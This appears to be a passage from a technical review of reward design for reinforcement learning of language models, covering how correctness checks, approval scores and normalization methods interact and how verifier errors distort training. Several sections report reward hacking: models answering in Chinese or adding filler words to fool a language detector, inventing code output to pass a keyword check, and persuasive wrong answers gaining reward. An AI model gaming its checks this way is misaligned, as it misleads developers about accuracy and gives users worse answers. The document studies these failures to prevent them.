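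In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty with a tiny weight had a large effect. One method they tested deducts the penalty from correct answers only, with a weight of 0.01, so every correct answer still earns at least 0.99 and a wrong one earns 0. After 800 training steps, accuracy on MATH500 was 76.0%, compared with 87.2% without the penalty, and the average answer was 1,349 tokens long instead of 5,788. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy hardly differed (41.4% and 41.0%).

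That pattern fits the arithmetic, since groups with all correct answers are more common on easy problems. But the division can't be the whole explanation. The researchers' own method multiplies the reward by a different length score and uses the same kind of normalization, yet reached 88.7% on MATH500.

### When a correct answer becomes less likely

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, prove that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage when the reward combines correctness with other scores. Write the reward as αa + u, where u is a weighted average of the other scores and lies between 0 and 1. Some correct answer must fall below the group's mean if the right answers as a whole average less than the group does. That condition simplifies to:

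mean u of wrong answers − mean u of right answers > α

The condition is that the wrong answers' lead on the other scores exceeds the weight on correctness, which is possible only if α is below 1. The proof also assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers and that correctness is independent of the other scores. Under independence, right and wrong answers have the same expected u, so the condition can hold only by chance.

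Yan and colleagues also argue that a correct answer can get a negative advantage only under this condition. That step is mistaken, because one unpopular correct answer can fall below the mean while the other correct answers are far above it. If c is the share of the group that is correct, the exact condition for a correct answer i is:

mean u of the whole group − uᵢ > α(1 − c)

With α = 1 and three-quarters of the group correct, an answer only has to trail the average by more than 0.25. This margin approaches zero as c approaches 1.

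A pure gate never meets the condition in the proof, because it always gives correct answers a higher average reward than wrong ones. It can still give a correct answer a negative advantage. Under the reward a·p, the mixed group in the table gets rewards of 0.9, 0.2, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.275, so the disliked correct answer gets a normalized advantage of −0.20, even though half the answers in the group are wrong.

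Bands can rule this out in mixed groups if they are narrow enough. Let w be the width of the upper band and g the gap between the two bands. The worst case for a group of n answers is one correct answer at the bottom of the upper band, one wrong answer at the top of the lower band, and all the others at the top of the upper band. The correct answer at the bottom still avoids a negative advantage if:

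(n − 2)·w ≤ g

HERO's narrow bands, with w = 0.1 and g = 0.9, meet this condition for groups of up to 11 answers, and the reward a·(1 + 0.1p) meets it for groups of up to 12. The wider bands of 0.6a + 0.4p fail it for any group of three or more, as does the Qwen2.5-Math reward, which has almost no gap. If every answer in a group is right, some answer must score below the mean under any design, unless all the rewards are equal.

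A negative advantage for a correct answer isn't always harmful. Li, Lou and colleagues consider it too strict to require a positive advantage for every good answer, and they protect only typical good answers. Accuracy stays the same if a disliked correct answer loses probability to a liked correct one, but it falls if the probability goes to wrong answers. When every answer in a group is correct, the group contains no wrong answers for training to make less likely.

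Yan and colleagues propose letting correctness set the sign of the advantage while the other scores set its size. Within each group, they rescale the other scores to a value m between 0 and 1. A correct answer gets an advantage of m, and a wrong one gets −(1 − m). They tested this on a model that writes proofs in Lean, with extra rewards for short proofs and for avoiding repetition.

| Training | MiniF2F problems solved | Average length on MiniF2F, in tokens | PutnamBench problems solved, out of 644 |
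|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 84.8% | 9,641 | 27 |
| Sum of rewards, standard GRPO | 83.2% | 7,903 | 24 |
| Sum of rewards, correctness sets the sign | 85.3% | 9,008 | 31 |

Training on the sum reduced accuracy, and the new rule restored it but reduced length by less. The sum did not work like a gate, though. Correctness was worth +1 or −1, and each of the two extra scores also ranged from −1 to 1, so a short wrong proof could outscore a long, repetitive correct one by 2 points. The model in the last row also trained on a larger share of hard problems. Once the policy solves a prompt often enough, the method returns to standard normalization, so it doesn't change groups where every answer is correct.

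### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, normalizes each reward across the group before adding the rewards together, whereas standard GRPO adds them first. Suppose a group has two answers and two yes/no rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, but GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalizes across the whole training batch to keep the updates at a stable size.

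Separate normalization can erase a priority that depends on the size of the rewards. Take a and 0.1p as two rewards for the mixed group. If a designer simply adds them, the disliked right answer earns 1.02 and the liked wrong one 0.09. Normalizing them separately gives:

| Answer | Correctness part | Approval part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, liked | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, disliked | 1 | −1 | 0 |
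| Wrong, liked | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, disliked | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The disliked right answer now ties with the liked wrong one. GDPO lets a designer apply weights after the normalization, and a weight of 0.1 on the approval part would put the right answer back ahead, 0.9 to −0.9.

Gating the approval reward also keeps the right answers ahead, because wrong answers then earn nothing from either reward. But approval counts for much more than it did with a·(1 + 0.1p), which gave the right answers totals of 1.07 and 0.93. With a and a·p as the two rewards, those totals are 2.69 and 0.80.

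*Two is better than one* (2026) treats this equalizing as an advantage. When a designer adds raw rewards before normalizing, the reward with the smaller spread loses influence in proportion to the ratio of the spreads. In the paper's experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalized separately but drifted down when they were added first. However, a small approval weight relies on that loss of influence.

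The practical guide *What Broke & Why* records a failed attempt to normalize five rewards separately and attributes the failure to a diluted correctness signal. Three later variants, one with gated rewards, also did worse than a single gated total. These results are weak evidence against separate normalization because they come from one project's logs and the gated variant ran out of memory around step 213.

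The same problem can arise within an answer. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu and Xie (2026) choose weights that give any correct answer in a valid format at least 1.60 and any wrong answer at most 1.45. They compute advantages by normalizing the reward for each section of the solution separately, and note that a higher total reward doesn't guarantee higher advantages. By their formula, a supporting function that fails its tests can earn 0.90 in a correct solution, less than the 0.96 a working one earns in a wrong solution.

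### Granting the easier reward only when the harder one is met

Liu and colleagues also tested a gate under both kinds of normalization. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn. A smaller model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped.

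Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint. The researchers then granted the length reward only to correct answers. The average in the table covers five math benchmarks, including AIME.

| Training | Who can earn the length reward | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
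|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.0% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Any answer | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Any answer | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Correct answers only | 68.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Correct answers only | 70.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised AIME accuracy under both methods. With GRPO, small losses on MATH, AMC and Olympiad problems canceled the gain, so the average didn't change. With GDPO, the average rose by 1.4 points, mostly from AIME, which has only 30 problems.

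The gate also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable. Lowering the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of answers over the limit.

So separate normalization can preserve a gate that is built into the reward. Length is an easier case than approval, though, because a program can measure it exactly. An approval score contains noise, which separate normalization would amplify too.

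### Keeping small differences small

The simplest way to keep approval differences small is to skip the division. The advantages in the group where every answer is right then run from −0.003 to 0.003, compared with about ±0.5 in the mixed group.

Li and colleagues explain why this helps with noisy scores in the diversity study described earlier. Suppose each reward-model score is an answer's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality varies within a group of answers with a standard deviation of 0.3, noise makes up 10% of the variance in the scores. In a second group, where the answers are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.05, noise makes up 80%. Dividing by the spread gives both groups updates of the same size, so the second group trains the policy mostly on noise.

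Skipping the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6% when the reward was an ordinary reward-model score. Two versions that also rewarded diversity gained 3.5 and 5.3 points. With yes/no rewards for math answers, skipping the division made little difference.

These experiments didn't use approval inside an accuracy gate, but the problem is probably worst there. Correctness is often the largest difference in quality between answers, and when every answer in a group is right, only differences such as wording and layout remain. Raters may easily disagree about those, so inconsistent human feedback has the most influence in these groups, even though the reward appears to give it the least influence there.

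Skipping the division is also risky, because the model may not learn the required output format. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a small model learning to call software tools, an average of 0% of its answers over five runs had the correct format, compared with 76% under standard GRPO.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, change what the algorithm divides by. The variance of a sum of two rewards is:

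Var(r₁ + r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) + 2·Cov(r₁, r₂)

If the two rewards tend to rise together, their covariance is positive, so the spread is larger and the updates are smaller. If they tend to move in opposite directions, the updates are larger. But the reward with the largest scale dominates the terms used to calculate the spread. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, and takes the square root of the total. The relative weights and the order of the answers within a group stay the same.

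A reward that doesn't vary within a group drops out of the calculation. In the all-right group, with a and 0.1·a·p as the two rewards, this leaves a divisor of 1, and the advantages stay between −0.003 and 0.003. In the mixed group, the advantages are about 0.30, 0.26, −0.28 and −0.28. The formula therefore keeps a small approval weight small, but Hu and colleagues designed it for a different purpose and didn't test it with human approval.

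The coding experiment combined seven rewards, including one for speed that only programs passing every test could earn. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of 228 LeetCode problems when trained with CorrGRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. The averages across four benchmarks were closer, at 51.5%, 48.9% and 47.3% respectively.

### Groups in which every answer fails

None of these normalizations helps a pure gate when every answer in a group fails, because the rewards are still identical. Such groups are common on hard problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) sampled eight answers per prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After one pass through the training data, all eight still failed on 39.9% of MATH prompts and 78.2% of prompts in DAPO-MATH, a harder set.

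HERO grades failed answers in every group. VeriGate trains on the accuracy check alone unless all the answers in a group fail, in which case it uses scores from a process reward model. Each reasoning step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 become credits of 1.6, 1.4 and 0.5. VeriGate then normalizes these credits across all the steps in the group.

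The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy check, standard GRPO | 24.8% |
| Accuracy check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores on every prompt | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores in failed groups only | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits on every prompt | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits in failed groups only | 27.8% |

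Restricting the step scores to failed groups made a large difference with both ways of combining them. The gain over standard GRPO was 3.0 points here and 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the spread, achieved more than half the gain without any step scores.

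In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model only on MATH problems that it had failed in all eight attempts after a first round of training. It averaged 24.7% with VeriGate and 14.9% with the check alone. Its accuracy on the hard problems stayed close to zero with both methods, so the step scores seem to have improved its reasoning more on easier problems than on the hard ones.

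VeriGate's normalization cancels any increase in credit that is the same for every step in the group, but one answer can still gain an advantage by adding steps. A fourth step with a score of 0.6 would raise the first step's credit from 1.6 to 2.2, even if the new step contributed nothing. Summed step scores led to a collapse in the PURE experiments, although VeriGate limits the risk by using them only in failed groups.

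Yan and colleagues respond to a failed group by sampling more answers until one passes or the attempts run out. With the extra sampling but without the sign rule, their model solved 36 PutnamBench problems, while standard GRPO with a correctness reward solved 27. The comparison is uneven because their model again trained on a larger share of hard problems and its reward also covered length and repetition. The extra sampling takes more compute, but when it succeeds, the policy has a correct answer to learn from.

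## Checks that reject correct answers

A correct answer gets no reward if the accuracy check wrongly rejects it. Such errors are common in mathematics.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a DeepSeek model answer each of about 250,000 math problems four times, and collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based check had rejected. Two language models then marked these answers again, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. The researchers reread 200 of those by hand and found one mistake.

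The 38% is the share of rejections that were wrong. Later papers sometimes call it the false-negative rate, but that is the share of correct answers that the check rejects. The model wrote about a million answers, so if the check accepted most of the rest, its false-negative rate was roughly 10%. The check made errors more often when Xu and colleagues trained models on harder problems, wrongly rejecting about 20% of all the models' answers.

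Recall, the share of correct answers that a check accepts, varies widely between checks and problem sets. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that over 99% of the answers accepted by three rule-based checks were correct, but that recall fell to 78% on a difficult problem set. In the test by Tao and colleagues mentioned earlier, recall was as low as 10.1% on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built.

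### Which answers the checks reject

In the *TinyV* sample, checks most often rejected correct answers because the reference or the policy's answer contained words instead of pure notation. The next most common cause was formatting, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checks by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period. Four configurations of common checks accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them used the same library with different settings, yet disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. With that library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. A real policy won't produce these rewrites equally often, so the percentages don't estimate how often a check errs in training.

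Unit tests, by contrast, usually err by accepting faulty programs, because they leave some cases untested. Judging models also tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a judging model had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, while a rule-based check had rates of 0% and 10.4%.

The difficulty of a problem also affects how often a check rejects correct answers. In another cited study, a judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

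### How random errors weaken the signal

Write FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate, and suppose the check's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, a correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The gap between them is:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.7. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that training shifts the policy toward correct answers when J is positive and toward wrong ones when it is negative. When J is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness.

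GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards. If q is the share of answers that the check accepts, the expected difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers in a large group is:

J / √(q(1 − q))

This formula implies that false positives and false negatives do different amounts of damage at different stages. The table shows this for a policy that is mostly wrong and one that is mostly right, with J at 0.5 for either kind of error.

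| Correct answers | No errors | FNR of 50% | FPR of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.29 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.01 | 2.29 |

When most answers are wrong, false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives because they affect more answers and add more to the spread. The reverse is true once most answers are correct. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, where the check often passes all the answers or fails them all.

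### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. The results are averages over five runs.

| FPR | FNR | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
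| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still improved when the check rejected 70% of its correct programs. At the same J, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives, as the formula predicts for a policy whose answers are mostly wrong.

The researchers argue that random errors slow training without changing the final accuracy, as long as J is positive. But their runs lasted only 1,410 steps, which is too short to test this. Their analysis also shows that the final accuracy does depend on J if the reward includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

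Random errors in the rewards harm some models much more than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the study reversed 30%.

### Errors that a policy can learn to avoid

Real checks tend to reject particular kinds of correct answer, and a policy can learn to stop writing them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such systematic errors with random ones on sums of long decimal numbers, whose answers a program can always verify. In two runs, the faulty check's result depended on whether the answer contained a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps.

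| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |

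Egashira and colleagues conclude that false negatives mostly delay learning. The Qwen results fit that conclusion, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the check rejected half of its correct answers at random and 8.9 points when it had to use the marker. OLMo might have caught up with more training. Random false negatives also hurt OLMo more than random false positives did, which fits the formula for a policy that is mostly right. Qwen showed a small difference in the other direction.

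In a more extreme test, the check rejected every answer written in English. The false-negative rate started near 100%, but both models eventually earned rewards. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Their accuracy recovered, but the answers would have been less useful to an English-speaking reader.

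In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found more damage when the check's errors depended on the answer's format. Their simulated check wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in risky formats, such as decimals. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on six math benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. J was 0.75 for ordinary formats and 0.35 for risky ones, so the simple theory predicts an improvement for both. The experiment didn't test false negatives alone, so false positives may explain part of the decline.

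### When approval depends on the check

None of these experiments included an approval score, so the effects described in this part and the next are derived from the reward formulas.

Suppose the check rejects the same fraction of correct answers (FNR) in every style and never accepts a wrong one. Under the product a·p, a correct answer with approval p earns (1 − FNR)·p on average and a wrong one earns 0. Every policy's average reward shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same under a gate that gives all rejected answers any fixed reward.

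In a weighted sum of correctness and approval, rejecting correct answers shrinks only the correctness term. The average reward is (1 − FNR) × accuracy + λ × average approval, which ranks policies as if the check made no errors and the weight on approval were λ / (1 − FNR). If the check also has random false positives, the effective weight is λ / J, where J = 1 − FNR − FPR.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the FNR is 40% and the FPR is 10%. J is then 0.5 and the effective weight is 1, so the best-liked wrong answer earns as much on average as the least-liked correct one. The bands 0.6a + 0.4p have λ = 2/3, so their effective weight reaches 1 when J falls to 2/3. An FNR of one-third is enough to cause this even if the FPR is zero, although an accepted answer always scores higher than a rejected one under these bands.

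Multiplying approval by the result of the accuracy check no longer prevents wrong answers from earning reward once the check has false positives. If the check passes 10% of wrong answers, a wrong answer with an approval score of 0.9 earns 0.09 on average. A correct answer with an approval score of 0.2 earns less than that if the check rejects more than 55% of correct answers.

Rejecting correct answers makes individual updates noisier, even when the ranking of policies stays the same. If a group consists of four correct answers, each with an approval score of 0.8, and the check rejects one of them, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others 0.58. These errors cancel out only over many samples.

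### A hidden penalty on style

If the check rejects correct answers more often in some styles than in others, it can change how the reward ranks those styles. Suppose a policy can present the same correct solutions in two styles. The check accepts the plain style 95% of the time, and readers give it an approval score of 0.6. It accepts the fuller style only 60% of the time, perhaps because the final answer comes in a sentence with units, but readers give that style 0.9. The average reward is the acceptance rate times the approval score, which is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for the plain style and 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the fuller one. Training therefore favors the style that readers like less, although the two are equally accurate.

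The table compares this rule with others. The last column shows how often the check would have to accept the fuller style for the two styles to earn the same reward. For HERO's bands, with α = β = 0.05, the calculation puts the plain style at the bottom of each band and the fuller style at the top.

| Reward | Plain style | Fuller style | Acceptance rate needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 0.95 | 0.60 | 95% |
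| HERO's bands | 0.90 | 0.65 | 85% |
| a + 0.5p | 1.25 | 1.05 | 80% |
| 0.6a + 0.4p | 0.81 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Product | 0.57 | 0.54 | 63% |

All five rules favor the plain style. The product rule comes closest to a tie because it lets approval change a correct answer's reward the most. HERO's narrow bands limit the influence of approval, so the check almost entirely determines which style is favored. Giving the check more priority over approval also gives more weight to the check's mistakes about format.

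A developer would have trouble noticing this. As the policy switches to the plain style, the pass rate rises from 60% to 95%, which looks like a large gain in accuracy. True accuracy hasn't changed, and readers like the answers less.

The switch to Chinese in Egashira and colleagues' experiment is the nearest test of this effect. It shows that a policy will change its style to satisfy a check, but the reward included no approval score that could have discouraged the change. Multiplying the check result by an approval score would probably not have prevented the switch. If the check rejects every English answer, those answers earn nothing, and a Chinese answer that passes with an approval score of 0.1 earns more.

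Some style changes are harmless, such as learning to put the final answer in the marked place. The penalty matters when the check rejects a style that is more useful to readers.

### Wrong answers that pass

A check can also accept wrong answers (false positives). The gate then bases their reward only on approval, so the most persuasive of these wrong answers gets the highest reward. It can also get a higher reward than a correct answer that people like less.

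Suppose 5% of the starting model's accepted answers are wrong, with an approval score of 0.9, and the rest are correct, with a score of 0.6. Suppose the reward also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, with strength β. The policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies the odds between two kinds of answer by e^(difference in reward / β). With β = 0.1, that factor is e³, or about 20, and the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 5% to 51%. If the reward uses the check alone, both kinds get a reward of 1 and the share stays at 5%.

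False positives can be harmful even without an approval score. Egashira and colleagues tried checks that accepted any answer containing a certain word. With "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo. With "python", it fell to 0.6% and 2.0%, because the models wrote code and invented its output instead of doing the sums. "Certainly" did less damage because a correct solution could open with it.

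Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze when wrong answers become a larger share of accepted answers. This can happen if the updates that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones increase the likelihood of accepted errors even more. The more common these errors are, the more they contribute to the next update.

They also prove that a developer can't detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and verdicts look the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. Their proof assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer, but similar reasoning applies when it does, because a verdict of "rejected" doesn't show whether the answer was wrong. The developer needs a separate source of information about correctness. An approval score could supply some, but only to the extent that people can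 recognize correct answers.

### Repairing the check and hearing appeals

The safest repair is to ignore differences that can't affect the meaning of an answer. Removing a final period or extra spaces before the comparison adds almost no false positives, but looser rules can add many. One check that Xin tested accepts numbers within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more.

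Another fix is to send rejected answers to a second model. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, called TinyV, to decide whether a rejected answer matches the reference answer. This second check added about 6% to training time. The table shows results for two models trained with and without this check.

| Model | Check | HardVerify-Math | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
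| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules only | 58.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules and appeals | 68.7% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules only | 62.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules and appeals | 69.1% | 60.0% |

Nearly all of the first model's gain came from HardVerify-Math. The training problems were also ones where the rule-based check was known to have rejected correct answers, so an appeals model had many mistakes to correct.

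Cai and colleagues used the same appeals model with a training set of mostly easy-to-check answers and got worse results. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks. The last column adds a statistical correction.

| Model | Rules only | Judging model only | Rules and appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
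| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models. New false positives are a likely reason, though the study doesn't establish this. Suppose an appeals model accepts 90% of the correct answers it reviews and 5% of the wrong ones. If 385 of 1,000 rejected answers are correct, it accepts about 347 of them and about 31 wrong ones. If only 50 are correct, it accepts 45 of them and about 48 wrong ones. An appeals model is therefore more useful when the original check rejects many correct answers.

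As Gupta and Joshi point out, the *TinyV* paper doesn't report the appeals model's false-positive rate. That rate matters more when approval is part of the reward, because every wrong answer accepted on appeal also receives its full approval score. TinyV is given the problem, the reference and the final answer, but not the policy's full solution, which should make it harder to mislead. If a judge is given the full solution, the same writing that earns high approval could also mislead the judge, making both scores wrong.

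### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a check's error rates can also correct the rewards without changing any verdicts. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do so. The backward correction replaces the verdict a with:

â = (a − FPR) / J

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the correction gives an accepted answer a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0. If the check's result is the whole reward, GRPO's normalization cancels this correction, so the researchers apply it without the normalization. If the reward were a weighted sum of the check's result and approval, the correction would have an effect even with normalization, because it would restore the intended weight on approval.

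The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR), which is the share of correct answers that the check rejects. It gives accepted answers a training weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1. With an FNR of 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers have a negative average weight, so training makes them less likely.

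In the experiment with format-dependent errors, average accuracy was 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction, and 31.9% with the forward correction. Some of the gain may come from skipping the normalization, which the uncorrected run used. With a real rule-based check, appeals and the forward correction together gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone.

Neither correction removes the penalty on style if it uses a single error rate for all answers. With an assumed FNR of 0.2, correct answers that the check rejects 5% of the time get an average forward weight of 0.15. Those that it rejects 45% of the time get −0.25, so training still discourages them.

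Dividing the reward by each style's acceptance rate could correct this. In the earlier example, this turns 0.57 into 0.6 and 0.54 into 0.9, so the fuller style earns the higher reward. But the developer would need a sample of answers known to be correct in each style, and the method would also magnify false positives. If the check accepts only 10% of correct answers in some style, every accepted answer in that style counts ten times as much, including the wrong ones.

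Another option is to occasionally use an accurate but resource-intensive check. Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, which mostly repaired the runs that had stalled, though the "python" run needed it on every second step. The policies usually kept their tricks and learned to combine them with correct reasoning.

### Softer gates and bands

A softer gate accepts answers that score above a chosen cutoff instead of requiring an exact match. Tao and colleagues measured the downside on 750 answers to the HardVerify-Math problems, using the reward model from HERO. The last column is calculated from the other two.

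| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based check | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Best rule-based check | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Judging model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, cutoff of 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |
| Reward model, cutoff of 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, cutoff of 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
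| Reward model, cutoff of 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |

Lowering the cutoff from 7 to 1 raises the acceptance rate by 29 percentage points for correct answers and 28 for wrong ones. The best rule-based check has a higher J than the reward model has at any of these cutoffs, but the reward model is clearly better than the strictest rule-based check. The case for a softer gate therefore depends on which check it would replace.

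A designer can instead keep the strict verdict and give rejected answers a fraction b of their approval score. In the style example, the fuller style receives a higher reward than the plain one once b exceeds about 0.09. But persuasive wrong answers then receive some reward too. If b exceeds about 0.22, a rejected wrong answer with an approval score of 0.9 receives a higher reward than an accepted correct answer with a score of 0.2. The safe range for b is therefore narrow, and it depends on approval scores and error rates that the designer may not know.

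Bands avoid that reversal. A wrongly rejected answer still earns less than every accepted one, but it can outrank the other rejected answers.

This helps most when the check rejects every answer in a group. Suppose a policy answers a hard problem correctly 20% of the time, and the check wrongly rejects half of its correct answers but accepts no wrong ones. If the errors are independent, the share of groups of eight with no accepted answer rises from 17% to 43%. With a gate, the policy learns nothing from those groups, but bands can reward a wrongly rejected answer if the second score ranks it first.

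Bands don't change any verdicts, so they add no false positives in the strict sense. But about 39% of the groups with no accepted answer also contain no correct answer, and in those groups bands based on human approval could reinforce only wrong answers.

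## How close each design comes to putting accuracy first

Two tests measure how close a reward comes to lexical priority. The first is whether every right answer earns more than every wrong answer, and the second is whether a more accurate policy always earns a higher average reward than a less accurate one. Many of the designs pass the first test, at least under some conditions. No design passes the second if it gives each answer one fixed reward that depends on approval.

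### Single answers

Right answers always rank above wrong ones if the lowest reward for a right answer is higher than the highest reward for a wrong one. In the table, a is the check's result and p is an approval score between 0 and 1. The table assumes the check makes no mistakes.

| Reward | Lowest for a right answer | Highest for a wrong answer | Right answers always come first if |
|---|---|---|---|
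| a + λp | 1 | λ | λ is below 1 |
| a·p | 0 | 0 | every right answer has some approval |
| Raw approval score if right, floor f if wrong | The lowest raw score | f | every raw score is above f |
| a·(1 + λp) | 1 | 0 | λ is zero or more |
| HERO's bands | 1 − β | α | α + β is below 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Just above 0 | Just below 0 | always |

OpenAI's rule-based rewards and the signed reward from the prover-verifier game fail this test. Products and minimums fail the equivalent test for a graded check.

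Full lexical priority would also rank wrong answers by approval, as sums and bands do but gates and products don't.

### Why the order of answers isn't enough

Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would be enough to put accuracy first if a policy could always produce a right answer to any prompt. The highest-earning answer to each prompt would then be right, so the policy with the highest average reward would never be wrong. The theorem by Kirchner and colleagues relies on a similar assumption.

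A real model can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so training favors ways of answering, each with some chance of being right. Suppose it can write dense derivations, which are right 90% of the time and have an approval score of 0.6, or friendly explanations, which are right 60% of the time and have a score of 1.0. As with VARL, the average reward under the product a·p is q·m, where q is the pass rate and m is the mean approval of the right answers. The dense style averages 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the friendly style 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60. Training therefore favors the friendly style, which produces four times as many wrong answers, even though every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one.

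Accuracy and approval trade off one for one in relative terms. If accuracy falls by 1% of its value, from 90% to 89.1%, a 1% rise in approval, from 0.600 to 0.606, almost exactly makes up for it. This tradeoff has no limit, so a policy that is rarely right can beat a more accurate one whose right answers get almost no approval.

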